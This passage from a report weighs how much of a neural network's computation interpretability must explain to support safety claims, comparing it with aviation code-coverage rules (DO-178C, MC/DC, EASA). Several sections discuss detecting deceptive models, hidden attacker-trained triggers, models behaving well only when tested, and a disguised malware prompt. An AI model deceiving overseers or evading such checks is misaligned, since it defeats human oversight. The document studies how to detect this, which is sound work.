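Weight decomposition splits a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights, with nothing left over. The weights are the closest counterpart to a program's source code because they form a complete, fixed list that an auditor can check. But accounting for every weight does not by itself explain anything. For example, a unit that computes 2a + 3b can be split into 2a and 3b, or into 2a + b and 2b. Both splits add up correctly, but on an input with only b present, the first needs one part and the second needs both.

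Researchers try to split a network into parts so that each input needs only a few of them. They test the split by removing the parts that an input supposedly doesn't need and measuring how much the output changes. The explained share depends on how many parts they keep and how closely the output matches the original. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues listed attribution-based parameter decomposition among approaches that had shown initial success in small-scale settings.

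Another approach is to train a network that is easier to explain. In weight-sparse training, developers force most of the weights to be zero, so that each unit has few connections. Researchers can then look for the smallest set of connections that performs a task at a given loss with the rest switched off. The result is a count of connections, not a percentage, and a smaller count means a simpler explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, places weight-sparse training among methods that build interpretability into a model's design. Even if researchers understood a sparse model completely, it would not explain an ordinary model that a developer had already trained.

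### The unexplained remainder

A team that finds unexecuted code can read it and ask why no test reached it. In an attribution graph, error nodes represent the unexplained part of the computation. They influence other nodes but receive no input themselves, so researchers cannot trace what caused them. Researchers have instead tried to determine how much of the unexplained part matters.

Some of the error may remain however large the autoencoder is. When Gao and colleagues fitted a curve relating an autoencoder's size to its error, the fit improved substantially after they added a term for error that does not shrink as the autoencoder grows. They suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or random noise that no list of features could compress. If so, a target of 100% of variance explained would be unattainable for reasons unrelated to safety.

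Some of the remainder also seems to have little effect on the model's behaviour. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared transcoders with a much simpler explanation, which keeps only the most active of the network's own neurons at each layer and applies a trained linear correction. On Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, the simpler explanation left much more variance unexplained but changed the model's predictions less. They concluded that part of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to behaviour. A rule would therefore favour the transcoder if it were based on variance, but the neurons if it were based on predictions.

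The unexplained share can be large where it matters most. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. This did not surprise them, because the prompt was unlike typical text and the transcoder was likely to predict the model's activity poorly on it. Attackers use unusual prompts deliberately, so an explained share averaged over ordinary text is a poor guide to how much is explained on their prompts, much as a test suite of normal inputs misses a program's error handling.

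### Reproducing a computation without understanding it

An explanation can easily get a perfect score without explaining anything. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that a network's own feed-forward layers have a replacement score of 1.0, because a copy of the network reproduces it exactly. Similarly, Gao and colleagues note that an autoencoder with unlimited features could reconstruct every possible pattern of activations perfectly, with one active feature at a time, by assigning each pattern its own feature. Such an autoencoder would be a lookup table with no structure to understand. Limiting the number of features makes this harder but doesn't guarantee that the features mean anything.

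None of the activation-based formulas measures whether anyone has described a feature correctly. A feature counts towards the explained share if it improves the reconstruction, even if its label is wrong or missing. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that is active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated scoring method gave a high mark to an explanation that covered every use of "stop", because the method gave too little weight to the cases where the explanation applied but the feature was inactive.

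Ameisen and colleagues made a similar mistake in their study of addition. They labelled one feature as representing sums that end in 5, because of the text that followed it, but it was active when the model added a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Both labels fit 36 + 59, but only the wrong one fits 41 + 54. The reconstruction error would have been the same with either label. They could find the mistake because they had tested every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, which is 10,000 prompts. Such a test isn't possible for a feature that concerns harmful requests, because nobody can list every input.

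Features also depend on the training run. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders from different random starting points and looked for features that appeared in both runs. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, some 9,800 had a strong match in another run. In one with a million features, only about 22,000 did. The matched features accounted for 30% of all feature activations in the smaller transcoder and 14% in the larger one. Two auditors could therefore measure the same network with the same method and end up with largely different lists of features. Two code coverage tools might apply a definition differently, but both would start from the same source file.

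Even a correct description of every feature might not describe the original network. Ameisen and colleagues note that a transcoder could reproduce a model's activations perfectly on its training data by a different method and behave differently on other inputs. They check by changing a feature's activation and seeing whether the original model responds as the graph predicts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. The predictions were reasonably accurate one layer later but got much worse over many layers.

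Researchers judge their understanding less favourably than the scores suggest. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic team reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is subjective and comes from people who know the method well and chose the prompts themselves, but unlike completeness, it reflects whether a person learned how the model reached its answer.

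Barez and colleagues propose evaluating interpretability claims on five dimensions instead of relying on one number. For a more direct measure of understanding, people or another model would predict each feature's activations from its written description alone. Researchers would then substitute the predicted activations into the network and measure the loss. Wrong or vague descriptions would lower the score. Gao and colleagues proposed a metric that uses simulated activations in this way, but it takes more computation than checking when a feature is active.

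## What thresholds for explained computation have been proposed

A rule that requires developers to explain some share of a network needs a reason why that share is high enough. Researchers have mostly debated the question in blog posts and online discussions, and several of their figures are rough estimates offered in passing. They disagree about the number and about whether any percentage could serve the purpose.

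### Listing every feature

Anthropic researchers have suggested that if someone could list every feature in a model, they could search the list for dangerous ones, such as a feature for deceiving the user. Finding no such feature would be evidence that the model does not deceive people. This approach, called enumerative safety, requires coverage of 100% of features, because any missing feature could be a dangerous one.

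In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) debated how much of a model an explanation has to cover before it bears on safety. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research were sceptical. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was more hopeful about the field but pessimistic about enumerative safety, which he thought would need something like 99.9% coverage. He gave no calculation for the figure, which seems to express his view that the argument left little room for missed features.

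### The argument for 99%

Greenblatt's figure was lower, but he derived it. He measured explanations of a whole language model by loss recovered. His baseline was a simple predictor that uses only how common each word is, or which words tend to follow the previous one. He then asked which weaker model would have the same loss as the original with the explanation in place, a comparison that Gao and colleagues later made for GPT-4's autoencoder.

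He estimated that an explanation that recovers less than 98% of GPT-4's loss brings the model down to the level of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. An explanation that scores 90% might therefore cover only abilities that GPT-3.5 already had, which were not the ones that worried him. He settled on about 99%, which he called "napkin math", and said that he should double-check the numbers.

Invented losses show how the argument works. Suppose the loss is 6.00 for the baseline, 2.08 for GPT-3.5 and 2.00 for GPT-4.

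| Loss recovered | Loss with the explanation in place | Share of GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.40 | None |
| 98% | 2.08 | None |
| 99% | 2.04 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 2.004 | 95% |

The last column depends on the 98% estimate but not on the losses. By Greenblatt's reasoning, 99% is a lenient threshold, because half of the improvement would still be missing.

This ties the threshold to capability rather than risk. Researchers would need a score of at least 98% to show that they have explained anything new in GPT-4, but even that wouldn't show that they have explained the dangerous part. The threshold also depends on the baseline and on which older model counts as safe, so someone would have to recalculate it for every new model. Nanda suggested instead measuring how much of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-2 is explained, but another participant pointed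 out that this only rescales the number and doesn't settle how high it has to be.

Nanda found the comparison with GPT-3.5 compelling but did not accept the 99% bar. He thought much of the safety-relevant difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came from a few places where only GPT-4 gets something right. If so, researchers could study those places directly. He also suspected that the ablations cause some of the lost performance, so a correct explanation could still score badly. The reply was that the explanation might be wrong in some important way.

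Explanations at the time were far below 99%. Nanda's best example was his students' explanation of a GPT-2 Small component that lowers the probability of repeating an earlier word. The explanation accounted for 77% of the component's effect on the loss, and a more specific version accounted for 30% to 40%.

In the comments on the dialogue, Rohin Shah wrote that researchers could not reach 99% even on single behaviours without including a large fraction of the model in the explanation. John Wentworth, who considered 99% a reasonable rule of thumb, attributed this to primitive methods. Shah guessed that the models were messy, in which case better methods would not solve the problem. If Shah is right, developers subject to a 99% rule would either fail it or have to submit an explanation too large for anyone to read.

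### Uses that need less

Greenblatt also listed ways in which interpretability might be useful without reaching 99%, and gave his doubts about each:

- Researchers could explain more than 98% of only the components that matter for safety. But it may be very hard to understand those components without understanding the others.
- They could choose tasks on which a new model is much better than the old one. If GPT-4 solves 50% of a set of programming problems and GPT-3.5 solves 20%, an explanation that solves 40% must contain a lot that the older model lacked. But so much of the model contributes to programming that this could be as hard as explaining 98% of its performance on ordinary text.
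- They could rule out a particular bad behaviour without understanding most of the model. But the behaviour could be in the part they have not explained.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, added a case in which a rough understanding would help. Suppose someone wants to use a model to tell true statements from false ones. The model has one feature for "this is true" and another for "humans believe this", and the two agree on every example people can label. A classifier trained on those examples could have learned either one. A researcher who has found both features can accept a statement only when both are active, or check which of them depends on features related to social reasoning. This requires some understanding of two features, so the explained share of the whole model could be close to zero.

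### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, first author of the study of GPT-4's autoencoder, defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post that gives his personal view. He compares testing a model from the outside to finding a bug by making a program print messages as it runs, where each message gives a little information and the overall picture can mislead. Looking inside the model is more like using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that future systems will probably be very different from current ones. A safety method is more likely to keep working on new systems, or at least to give some warning before it fails, if developers know why it works.

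Gao sets no percentage, but his target is in effect 100%. He proposes measuring progress by substituting activations predicted from the features' written descriptions, or by applying causal scrubbing to a circuit (the set of parts that supposedly produces a behaviour). In both cases, the model should perform as well as before. But he also reports that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest measures researchers can think of, and that the field has to use weaker ones in the meantime. A regulator who adopted the strongest measures today would have to reject every model.

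As evidence of progress, Gao compares circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. A circuit published in 2022 contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, while his team's recent circuits need only about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because his team trained new models to be easier to interpret and the 2022 circuit came from an ordinary model. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes the work as "a very ambitious bet" with a long way to go before anyone fully understands the most powerful models. Gao gives an interpretable GPT-1, a 2018 model, as an example of what the field could achieve.

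One commenter told Gao that full understanding was unattainable. The commenter argued that answering a question about a model with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it invalidates the answer, and that a model contains far more detail than a person can take in. The commenter had once hoped that strong but imperfect arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic because of complications such as self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate for an ablated one. Another commenter defended the goal, arguing that a model may learn to evade any partial signal that developers optimise against. Full understanding might be harder to evade, and would let developers correct the cause of a problem.

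### Partial evidence alongside other safeguards

Nanda (2025) takes the opposite position in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He does not expect any current research to produce highly reliable ways of checking whether superintelligent systems are safe, and recommends interpretability as one layer of defence among several. He points out a major difficulty: researchers who find no mechanism for deception cannot easily know that they didn't just miss it.

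The summary of Nanda's 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, suggests that understanding 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, combined with other techniques, should be enough to get by. This seems more like an illustration of his attitude than a requirement.

The benefit of combining methods depends on whether they fail in the same cases. Suppose interpretability and behavioural tests each miss 10% of deceptive models. Together they miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if the same well-hidden models escape both. For Nanda's approach, the share of computation explained therefore matters less than whether interpretability catches problems that the other safeguards miss.

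His team adopted the same approach in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team moved away from reverse engineering whole models and now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for the safety problems it wants to solve. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same month, Nanda cites Anthropic's research on Claude Sonnet as an example of useful work. Anthropic's researchers altered the model's internal representation of being tested, which helps show whether it behaves well only when it recognises a test. They had to find that representation, but they did not have to explain any particular share of the model.

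Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also set a target, based on problems found rather than computation explained. In a 2025 essay, he wrote that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, and he compared the long-term goal to a highly accurate MRI scan of a model. Explaining most of the network is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet the 2027 target.

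*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises this shift. If interpretability work has to outperform simpler methods on a task, the work that survives will be whatever does so, whether or not it produces understanding. Researchers who could supply the explanations a coverage threshold needs would then have little reason to do so.

### Sufficient for whom

Safety engineers approach the question through the safety case, which is an assurance case for the claim that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, wrote a reusable argument for the claim that a system is "sufficiently interpretable in the intended context". Developers who use it have to show three things:

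- The method is right. It gives the kind of explanation that people need, and the explanation is faithful enough to how the model really works.
- The context is right. Explanations reach the people who need them, at the right time and in the right setting. A doctor may need one with every diagnosis, while a self-driving car may have to supply one only after an incident.
- The format is right, so that those people can understand the explanation.

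Ward and Habli's example is a DeepMind system that detects eye disease. One neural network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and a second uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians normally work in the same order, so they can use the map to judge whether the diagnosis makes sense. Nobody had explained the computation inside either network, yet Ward and Habli treat the system as interpretable enough for the clinicians who use it.

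The example works because the second network receives only the map, so clinicians can see everything the diagnosis is based on. A chatbot has no comparable point where a person could inspect all the information behind an answer. A clinician also judges only one diagnosis at a time, whereas a regulator worried about deception has to consider inputs nobody has tried yet, so the same pattern would require a different method for regulators.

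Ward and Habli ask for a "desired level of fidelity" but give no procedure for choosing it, so two assessors could disagree about the same system, as they can under DO-178C. Ward and Habli also warn that high-fidelity explanations can mislead. An explanation may not reflect cause and effect, several quite different explanations may fit equally well, and a small change in the input may produce a very different explanation. Even with an agreed level of fidelity, developers would have to argue that the explanation was relevant and that its audience had understood it.

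### False assurance from a partial search

Barez and colleagues regard false confidence as perhaps the most insidious risk of interpretability. In their example, a team examines 30% of a model's computations, if that share could be measured, and reports finding no deception circuit, though one could be in the other 70%.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model contains a deceptive mechanism, in a single place that is equally likely to be anywhere in the network. If researchers search part of the network and find nothing, the table gives the remaining chance that the model contains one.

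| Share examined | Researchers always recognise the mechanism | They recognise it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 0% | 5.3% |

If researchers recognise the mechanism only half the time, examining the last 10% of the network hardly changes the result. Barez and colleagues give an example of how recognition can fail. After safety training, a team examines the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds that none causes deception, and concludes that the model is safer. But features with harmless descriptions can also contribute to deception.

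The sceptics in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* raised a related concern that even if researchers rewrote a model as a huge program whose every part made sense, the parts might interact to produce deception that nobody foresaw. For such reasons, one of them thought interpretability was unlikely ever to cut the odds of deception by more than a factor of ten. The table shows roughly that reduction for a 90% search with perfect recognition. Someone in the dialogue also remarked that there is probably no single threshold, because the strength of the evidence for safety varies with the share explained. The calculation supports this and shows that the strength also depends on how well researchers recognise what they are looking at.

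Most such searches also examine a transcoder or autoencoder in place of the model, so a mechanism missing from the substitute may still be present in the model. Barez and colleagues suggest looking for a theory that would limit how much the substitute's computation can differ from the model's at a given reconstruction score. Such a limit would give a coverage threshold a mathematical basis, but so far it is only a suggestion.

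Even thorough explanations of small networks can turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe research on networks that learn group operations, a generalised form of arithmetic. One team published an explanation of the learned method in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete.

They propose that the report on each search state what fraction of the behaviours, features or computations the team examined and with which tools, and claim no more than that. For example, a team could report that it found no deception circuit among the connections whose influence scores were in the top 10%. Developers should also use behavioural tests, adversarial tests and, where possible, formal verification.

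Barez and colleagues argue that waiting for complete understanding could delay useful products and the feedback that comes from real use, and that partial understanding with strong behavioural safeguards may be enough for general services. They would let developers deploy models on the basis of "rigorously defined pragmatic thresholds", except in special cases such as high-stakes domains. They give no figure, so developers and regulators would still have to define those thresholds.

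Stating what fraction of a model has been examined could have some effect even without a threshold. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* reports that Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, expects the part of a model that nobody understands to start looking alarming once it becomes normal to understand some of it. He compares this to bridge building. People who have only seen builders pile up wood may not worry about a bigger bridge, but people who have seen a proper structural analysis will notice when that analysis is missing.

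### The proposals as thresholds

| Proposal | Unit counted | Share required | Grading by criticality | Rule for a shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enumerative safety | Features | All, or about 99.9% in Nanda's 2023 estimate | None | None |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | Loss recovered on ordinary text | About 99% | None | Use interpretability for narrower purposes |
| Gao, 2025 | Performance kept when explanations replace activations | No loss of performance | None | Improve the methods |
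| Nanda's interview with Wiblin, 2025 | Concepts | 90%, 90% of the time | None | Rely on other safeguards too |
| Amodei, 2025 | Problems detected | Most | None | None |
| Ward and Habli, 2020 | What the audience needs to know | Enough for the context | By use and audience | Fix flaws in the next round of development |
| Barez and colleagues, 2026 | Behaviours, features or computations | No figure | Stricter in high-stakes domains | State the share, narrow the claim and add other tests |

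None of these proposals bases its threshold on evidence about how often models turn out to be dangerous when a given share of their computation has been explained. Greenblatt's 99% comes closest, but it rests on a rough estimate about two particular models and on the assumption that the older one was safe. The two proposals that vary their requirements by use or by stakes give no numbers.

The proposals also include few rules for what to do when too little computation is explained. Nanda, like Barez and colleagues, would compensate for unexplained computation with other safeguards. This is reasonable, but no proposal requires a developer to investigate and account for each unexplained part before release.

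In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) recommend validating interpretability measures before treating them as safety metrics. They are concerned more generally that a measure tends to become less informative once people optimise for it. For the share of computation explained, validation would mean showing that models with higher scores have fewer hidden problems.

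Some proposals measure something other than the share of computation explained. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* uses the length of the explanation, and aims to explain a behaviour of GPT-3 with no more than the model's own 175 billion parameters. Auditing exercises measure how many deliberately planted problems investigators can find in a model with a given method.

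## Where the comparison fails for learned weights, and where it holds

None of the proposed thresholds comes with a procedure for investigating the unexplained part of a network. Aviation's procedure relies on requirements, an agreed list of parts, and a report of every gap. A trained network has none of these by default.

### Weights do not trace to requirements

When tests miss some code, engineers can tell a missing test from a missing requirement or dead code only if the requirements are detailed enough to match individual pieces of code.

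Learned weights have no such requirements. SAE International, a standards body for the aerospace and car industries, and EUROCAE have been writing a standard for machine learning in aviation. Their presentation on the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), identifies the lack of traceability as a gap in the current rules, because a machine develops a learned model's low-level design, which does not trace directly to functional needs.

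Borg (2019), in *Explainability First! Cousteauing the Depths of Neural Networks*, asked what a safety requirement could trace to instead. In his example, a self-driving car on a motorway must stay at least 50 metres behind the vehicle ahead, and it perceives that vehicle with a neural network. He suggested three possible answers and called the question an open challenge. Each has a serious weakness:

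- **The weights.** Nearly every weight takes part in processing every image, so nearly every weight would trace to this requirement, and to every other requirement on the same network.
- **The training examples.** These show what the developers wanted the network to learn, but the network may have learned something else that fits the same examples.
- **A human-interpretable model of the network.** Engineers could trace a requirement to a readable part of such a model. But the unexplained share of a network is by definition what the readable model leaves out.

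Suppose a network controls the relief valve, and one of its units is active only when the pressure reading is negative. With a program, the team could ask the programmer why the code handled negative readings, but the network's unit exists only because it lowered the error on the training examples. The team can remove the unit and test whether the network gets worse. If the network gets worse, the unit does something, but the team still doesn't know whether anyone wants it to. If performance stays the same, the unit could be useless, a backup for another unit, or a response to an emergency that the test data omits.

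The team can make some progress by searching the training data. If it finds 40 recordings from a broken sensor in which the valve stayed shut, it has probably found the source of the unit and can decide what the valve should do when the sensor breaks. This resembles the missing-requirement case in gap resolution. The approach works because the network has a single input and people can say how a valve ought to behave.

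Even if we treat next-token prediction as a language model's requirement and trace every weight to it, the trace is useless for finding unintended functions. Predicting how a liar would continue a sentence meets that requirement as well as predicting how an honest person would.

### The list of parts depends on the method

A program has a definite list of statements, and the list is complete because nothing outside the program can run. A network's list of features, however, depends on how researchers trained the autoencoder or transcoder that produced it. If they have described 30,000 of 32,000 features, they can report 94% coverage. If they train a larger autoencoder with a million features on the same network and describe 30,000 of those, they can report only 3%, although they may understand the network about as well as before.

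Software has a milder version of this problem. Engineers disagreed for years about what counts as a decision, and the authorities reduced the disagreement by recommending one interpretation. A regulator could similarly specify the autoencoder's type, size and training data, and ignore any feature that did not reappear when researchers repeated the training from different random starting points. Two auditors would then get much the same list of features.

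However, an agreed list can still be incomplete. CAST's two readings of "decision" counted different things in the same source code, and an engineer who suspected a gap could read the rest of the code. When an autoencoder misses part of a network's computation, the missing part goes into the reconstruction error, where it is unlabeled and nobody can count it. An auditor could therefore find that researchers had described 100% of the features on the agreed list, and still not know how many it omits.

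Everyone can agree on a complete list of a network's neurons and weights. But the share of neurons that tests activate turned out to be a poor guide to errors, and a list of weights has no meaning until somebody groups them into parts that a person can understand. So far, no list is both complete and understandable.

### An average hides rare behaviour

A coverage tool lists every statement that the tests missed, no matter how rarely it runs in service. The explained share is usually an average over a sample of text, so it weights each behaviour by how often it appears in that sample.

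Suppose a language model has a behaviour that appears on one token in a million, and an explanation of the model omits it. When the explanation replaces the original activations, the loss on that token rises by 10 nats (units of loss based on the natural logarithm), so the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. But the average loss rises by only 10 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.00001 nats.

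Suppose the gap between the baseline loss and the original loss is 5 nats. A threshold of 99.9% loss recovered allows the loss to increase by 0.1% of that gap, or 0.005 nats. This is 500 times the increase from omitting the behaviour, so an explanation could omit 500 such behaviours and still pass if it was perfect everywhere else. A threshold would have to be above 99.9998% to reject an explanation that omitted only one such behaviour.

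An evaluation on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens covers 128,000 tokens. If a behaviour occurs about once per million tokens, the evaluation has only a 12% chance of including it. Researchers would need about 3 million tokens for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Researchers can improve on the average in two ways, but neither fully solves the problem:

- They can measure the explained share on text that they expect to trigger dangerous behaviour. If the behaviour appeared on one token in a thousand of that text, omitting it would raise the average loss by 0.01 nats, and the explanation would fail the 99.9% threshold. But researchers have to know what kind of text to collect, and they cannot know this for a hidden trigger that an attacker trained into the model.
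- They can list every token on which the explanation raises the loss by more than, say, 1 nat. This would be much closer to a code coverage report, because someone could investigate each item. But the list would include only tokens from the sample, whereas a coverage tool can list code that no test has ever reached.

Code coverage does not find every rare failure either, but it reveals code for a rare case even if no test includes that case. In the satellite software, the audit found code for handling a failed magnetometer although no magnetometer had failed in simulation. An explained share based on activations cannot do this, because a feature that is inactive throughout the sample contributes nothing to the score.

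### A ladder of evidence about features

Aviation's practice of grading requirements by criticality transfers better to interpretability than its units of coverage do. For more dangerous models, interpretability researchers could require stronger evidence about the same features instead of a higher coverage percentage. The table gives one way to do this, devised for this report and not taken from any standard or published proposal.

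| Step | What researchers have shown about a feature | Closest software measure |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | It was active on at least one test input, and someone has described what it represents | Statement coverage |
| Contrasted | The description fits both inputs that make it active and inputs that leave it inactive | Decision coverage |
| Isolated | Changing this feature alone changes the output as the description predicted | MC/DC |

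The addition feature that Anthropic researchers first mislabelled illustrates the differences. The wrong label was sums that end in 5, and the right one is a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Both labels fit 36 + 59, so either would count as observed. The feature is inactive on 41 + 54, which also sums to 95, so the wrong label fails the contrasted step.

To reach the isolated step, researchers would suppress the feature while the model computes 36 + 59 and check the answer. If the feature helps to produce the last digit, the model should become less likely to answer with a number ending in 5. It should still get the first digit right, because the feature's description doesn't mention that digit. A feature with a correct description can still fail this test if the model doesn't use the feature for anything.

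The isolated step is stricter than MC/DC in one respect because, like observable MC/DC, it requires the change to reach the output.

In other respects the step is weaker than MC/DC. A condition is either true or false, but a feature has a strength, so researchers have to choose how much to change it, and a different choice could give a different result. More seriously, a tester working under DO-178C takes the expected result from a requirement, while researchers take it from their own description of the feature, which they wrote after observing the network. This is like writing a test from the code and treating whatever the code does as correct. Researchers can reduce the problem by recording the prediction in advance and testing it on inputs they did not use to write the description. A correct prediction would show that they understand the feature, but someone would still have to judge whether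 the behaviour is wanted.

The work would also take one person 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years, at one minute for each of the 30 million features in the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers would have to use a language model to write the descriptions and predictions, and then find a way to check that model's work.

Reserving the isolated step for features that look dangerous would save effort but could miss features that contribute to harmful behaviour despite a harmless description. Researchers often can't identify these until they have tested them. Aviation engineers avoid this circularity by setting the software level based on the consequences of failure, before anyone examines the code. A developer could likewise choose the step based on the harm a model could do in its intended use, then apply that step to every feature.

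Nobody has tested whether models whose features reach a higher step have fewer hidden problems. Experience with MC/DC is a reason for caution, since the satellite audit found most of its problems without the strictest measure. The contrasted step might similarly provide most of the benefit with much less effort.

### Redundant features

Changing one feature at a time can give the wrong result if the network has a backup. Suppose a model has two features that respond to harmful requests, and it refuses if either one is active. When both are active, turning off one doesn't change the refusal, so the test can wrongly suggest that the feature has no effect on refusals.

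| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Response to a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | Refuses |
| Suppressed | Active | Refuses |
| Active | Suppressed | Refuses |
| Suppressed | Suppressed | Complies |

On a real harmful request, both features are active and together produce the refusal. Suppressing either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them separately will conclude that neither matters.

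In code, a tester can easily isolate the effect of each condition. For the decision "A or B", the MC/DC tests are TF, FT and FF, which show the effect of each condition while the other is false. The tester never needs TT, where changing one condition alone leaves the result unchanged. Ablation researchers start from the equivalent of TT, because that is what natural inputs usually give them.

The two features behave like coupled conditions, so researchers can borrow the idea behind masking MC/DC by suppressing feature 2 throughout and comparing the results with feature 1 active and suppressed. Unlike software testers, who usually have to find an input that produces the combination they want, researchers can set a feature directly. This is an advantage, but it may put the network into a state that no real input produces.

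Finding the backup is harder in a network than in code. A coverage tool can list every condition in a decision, but a network isn't divided into decisions, so any feature could be a backup for any other. Thirty million features make about 450 trillion pairs, and checking pairs is not enough if a feature has two backups. Researchers can narrow the search with an attribution graph, but they may miss backups if the graph is inaccurate.

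Testing a feature in isolation can therefore show that it has an effect in that context, if the output changes as predicted, but a test that changes nothing doesn't show that the feature is irrelevant. A threshold that let developers dismiss features on the basis of such tests would reward them for failing to find the backups.

### Learned weights as parameter data

DO-178C already has rules for data that influences a program's behaviour without changing its executable code. It calls such data a parameter data item when engineers manage it as a separate item. For example, a manufacturer might store the relief valve's pressure limit in a file, so that it can sell the same program with a limit of 100 bar for one aircraft and 120 bar for another.

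A file of network weights seems to fit this definition, because the program that runs the network stays the same and the weights determine what it does. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes machine learning as a paradigm in which "data and code drive the function instead of code only". The report came from a joint project between the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss flight software company.

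But the rules depend on people being able to check the data item by item. Engineers must show that every element of the file has the correct value and that the file contains nothing that the high-level requirements do not define. They may verify the data separately from the program only if, among other conditions, they can verify all the behaviour that results from the data. Checking the value of a pressure limit is straightforward because the requirement gives the number. No requirement specifies what a particular weight should be, and two networks with completely different weights can perform equally well.

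DO-178C also requires verification to cover every element of a parameter data file. For a table of limits, engineers must test each limit, but a single test input would nearly satisfy the requirement for a neural network, because one input uses nearly all the weights. Ashmore and Banks note that requirements-based testing of ordinary software works only if a specific requirement captures any behaviour that depends strongly on data. Nearly all of a neural network's behaviour depends strongly on data.

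### What EASA puts in place of structural coverage

EASA's concept paper on machine learning applications (Issue 02, March 2024) is the most detailed aviation guidance on learned components. It sets out objectives that EASA expects to become part of future rules, and covers systems that assist people or work with them under their supervision.

The paper's central idea is learning assurance, which requires developers to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the trained component meets its requirements at a specified level of performance, copes with disturbances and works on new data. Developers define the conditions in which the component will operate, collect data that represents those conditions, train the model, test it on separate data, and check that it behaves the same way on the aircraft's hardware.

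The table compares how DO-178C and the EASA paper check that this testing was thorough.

| What engineers check | DO-178C, level C | EASA's concept paper |
|---|---|---|
| Tests cover the requirements | High-level and low-level requirements | Requirements for the learned component |
| Tests cover the structure | Statement coverage | Ordinary software rules for the program that runs the model |
| Tests cover the conditions of use | Normal and abnormal inputs from the requirements | The whole range of operating conditions, including all pairs of parameters |
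| No unintended function | Structural coverage analysis | Checks on the data and learning process, supported by explainability |

EASA now in effect measures coverage of the conditions a component will meet instead of coverage of its internals. This solves the problem of what to count, because engineers can agree on a list of conditions before anyone trains a model. Suppose a landing system has ten parameters, such as visibility and the angle of the sun, and engineers divide each into five ranges. There are almost 10 million combinations of ranges, but only 1,125 pairs of ranges from different parameters. Each test covers 45 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all.

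Like MC/DC, this is a compromise between testing each factor separately and testing every combination. It could miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as fog, a low sun and a wet runway. It also cannot reveal a behaviour that depends on something engineers did not think to list as a parameter, whereas structural coverage is meant to expose developers' undocumented choices.

EASA partly addresses that weakness with tests that are not based on requirements. It asks developers to test inputs from outside the operating conditions and adversarial inputs that could disrupt the component. Under DO-178C, such tests would count towards structural coverage only if they traced to a requirement.

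The developer must also identify who needs explanations during development, certification and accident investigation, and what they need. The explanations should at least help strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, detect remaining bias, and support the claim that the component has no unintended behaviour. The last purpose is very close to the official reason for structural coverage in DO-178B.

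But EASA attaches no number to it. The developer chooses and documents the methods, and the paper's examples, such as maps of the parts of an image that influenced the answer, come from image recognition. EASA calls these examples illustrative and expects better techniques to emerge. It also treats learning assurance as a precondition for explainability, writing that without the confidence learning assurance provides, "AI explainability is impractical." An interpretability threshold would use explanations to decide whether a model deserves confidence, whereas EASA wants confidence from other evidence first.

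In the paper, EASA also accepts that developers may not always be able to open the "black box" far enough to meet every objective, and asks them to reduce the remaining risk in other ways. Developers must also design the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the intended conditions and whether its outputs and confidence stay within set limits. Unlike gap resolution, these measures do not require anyone to find out what the unexplained part does.

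The strictest part of the guidance limits where developers can use machine learning. EASA will initially accept no learned component at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data has no correct answers attached, it will accept only level D. Developers may not get around the limit by arguing that other parts of the system justify a lower level for the component. DO-178C requires decision coverage at levels A and B, so EASA has not had to find a substitute for the stricter coverage measures.

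### Aviation's rules in progress

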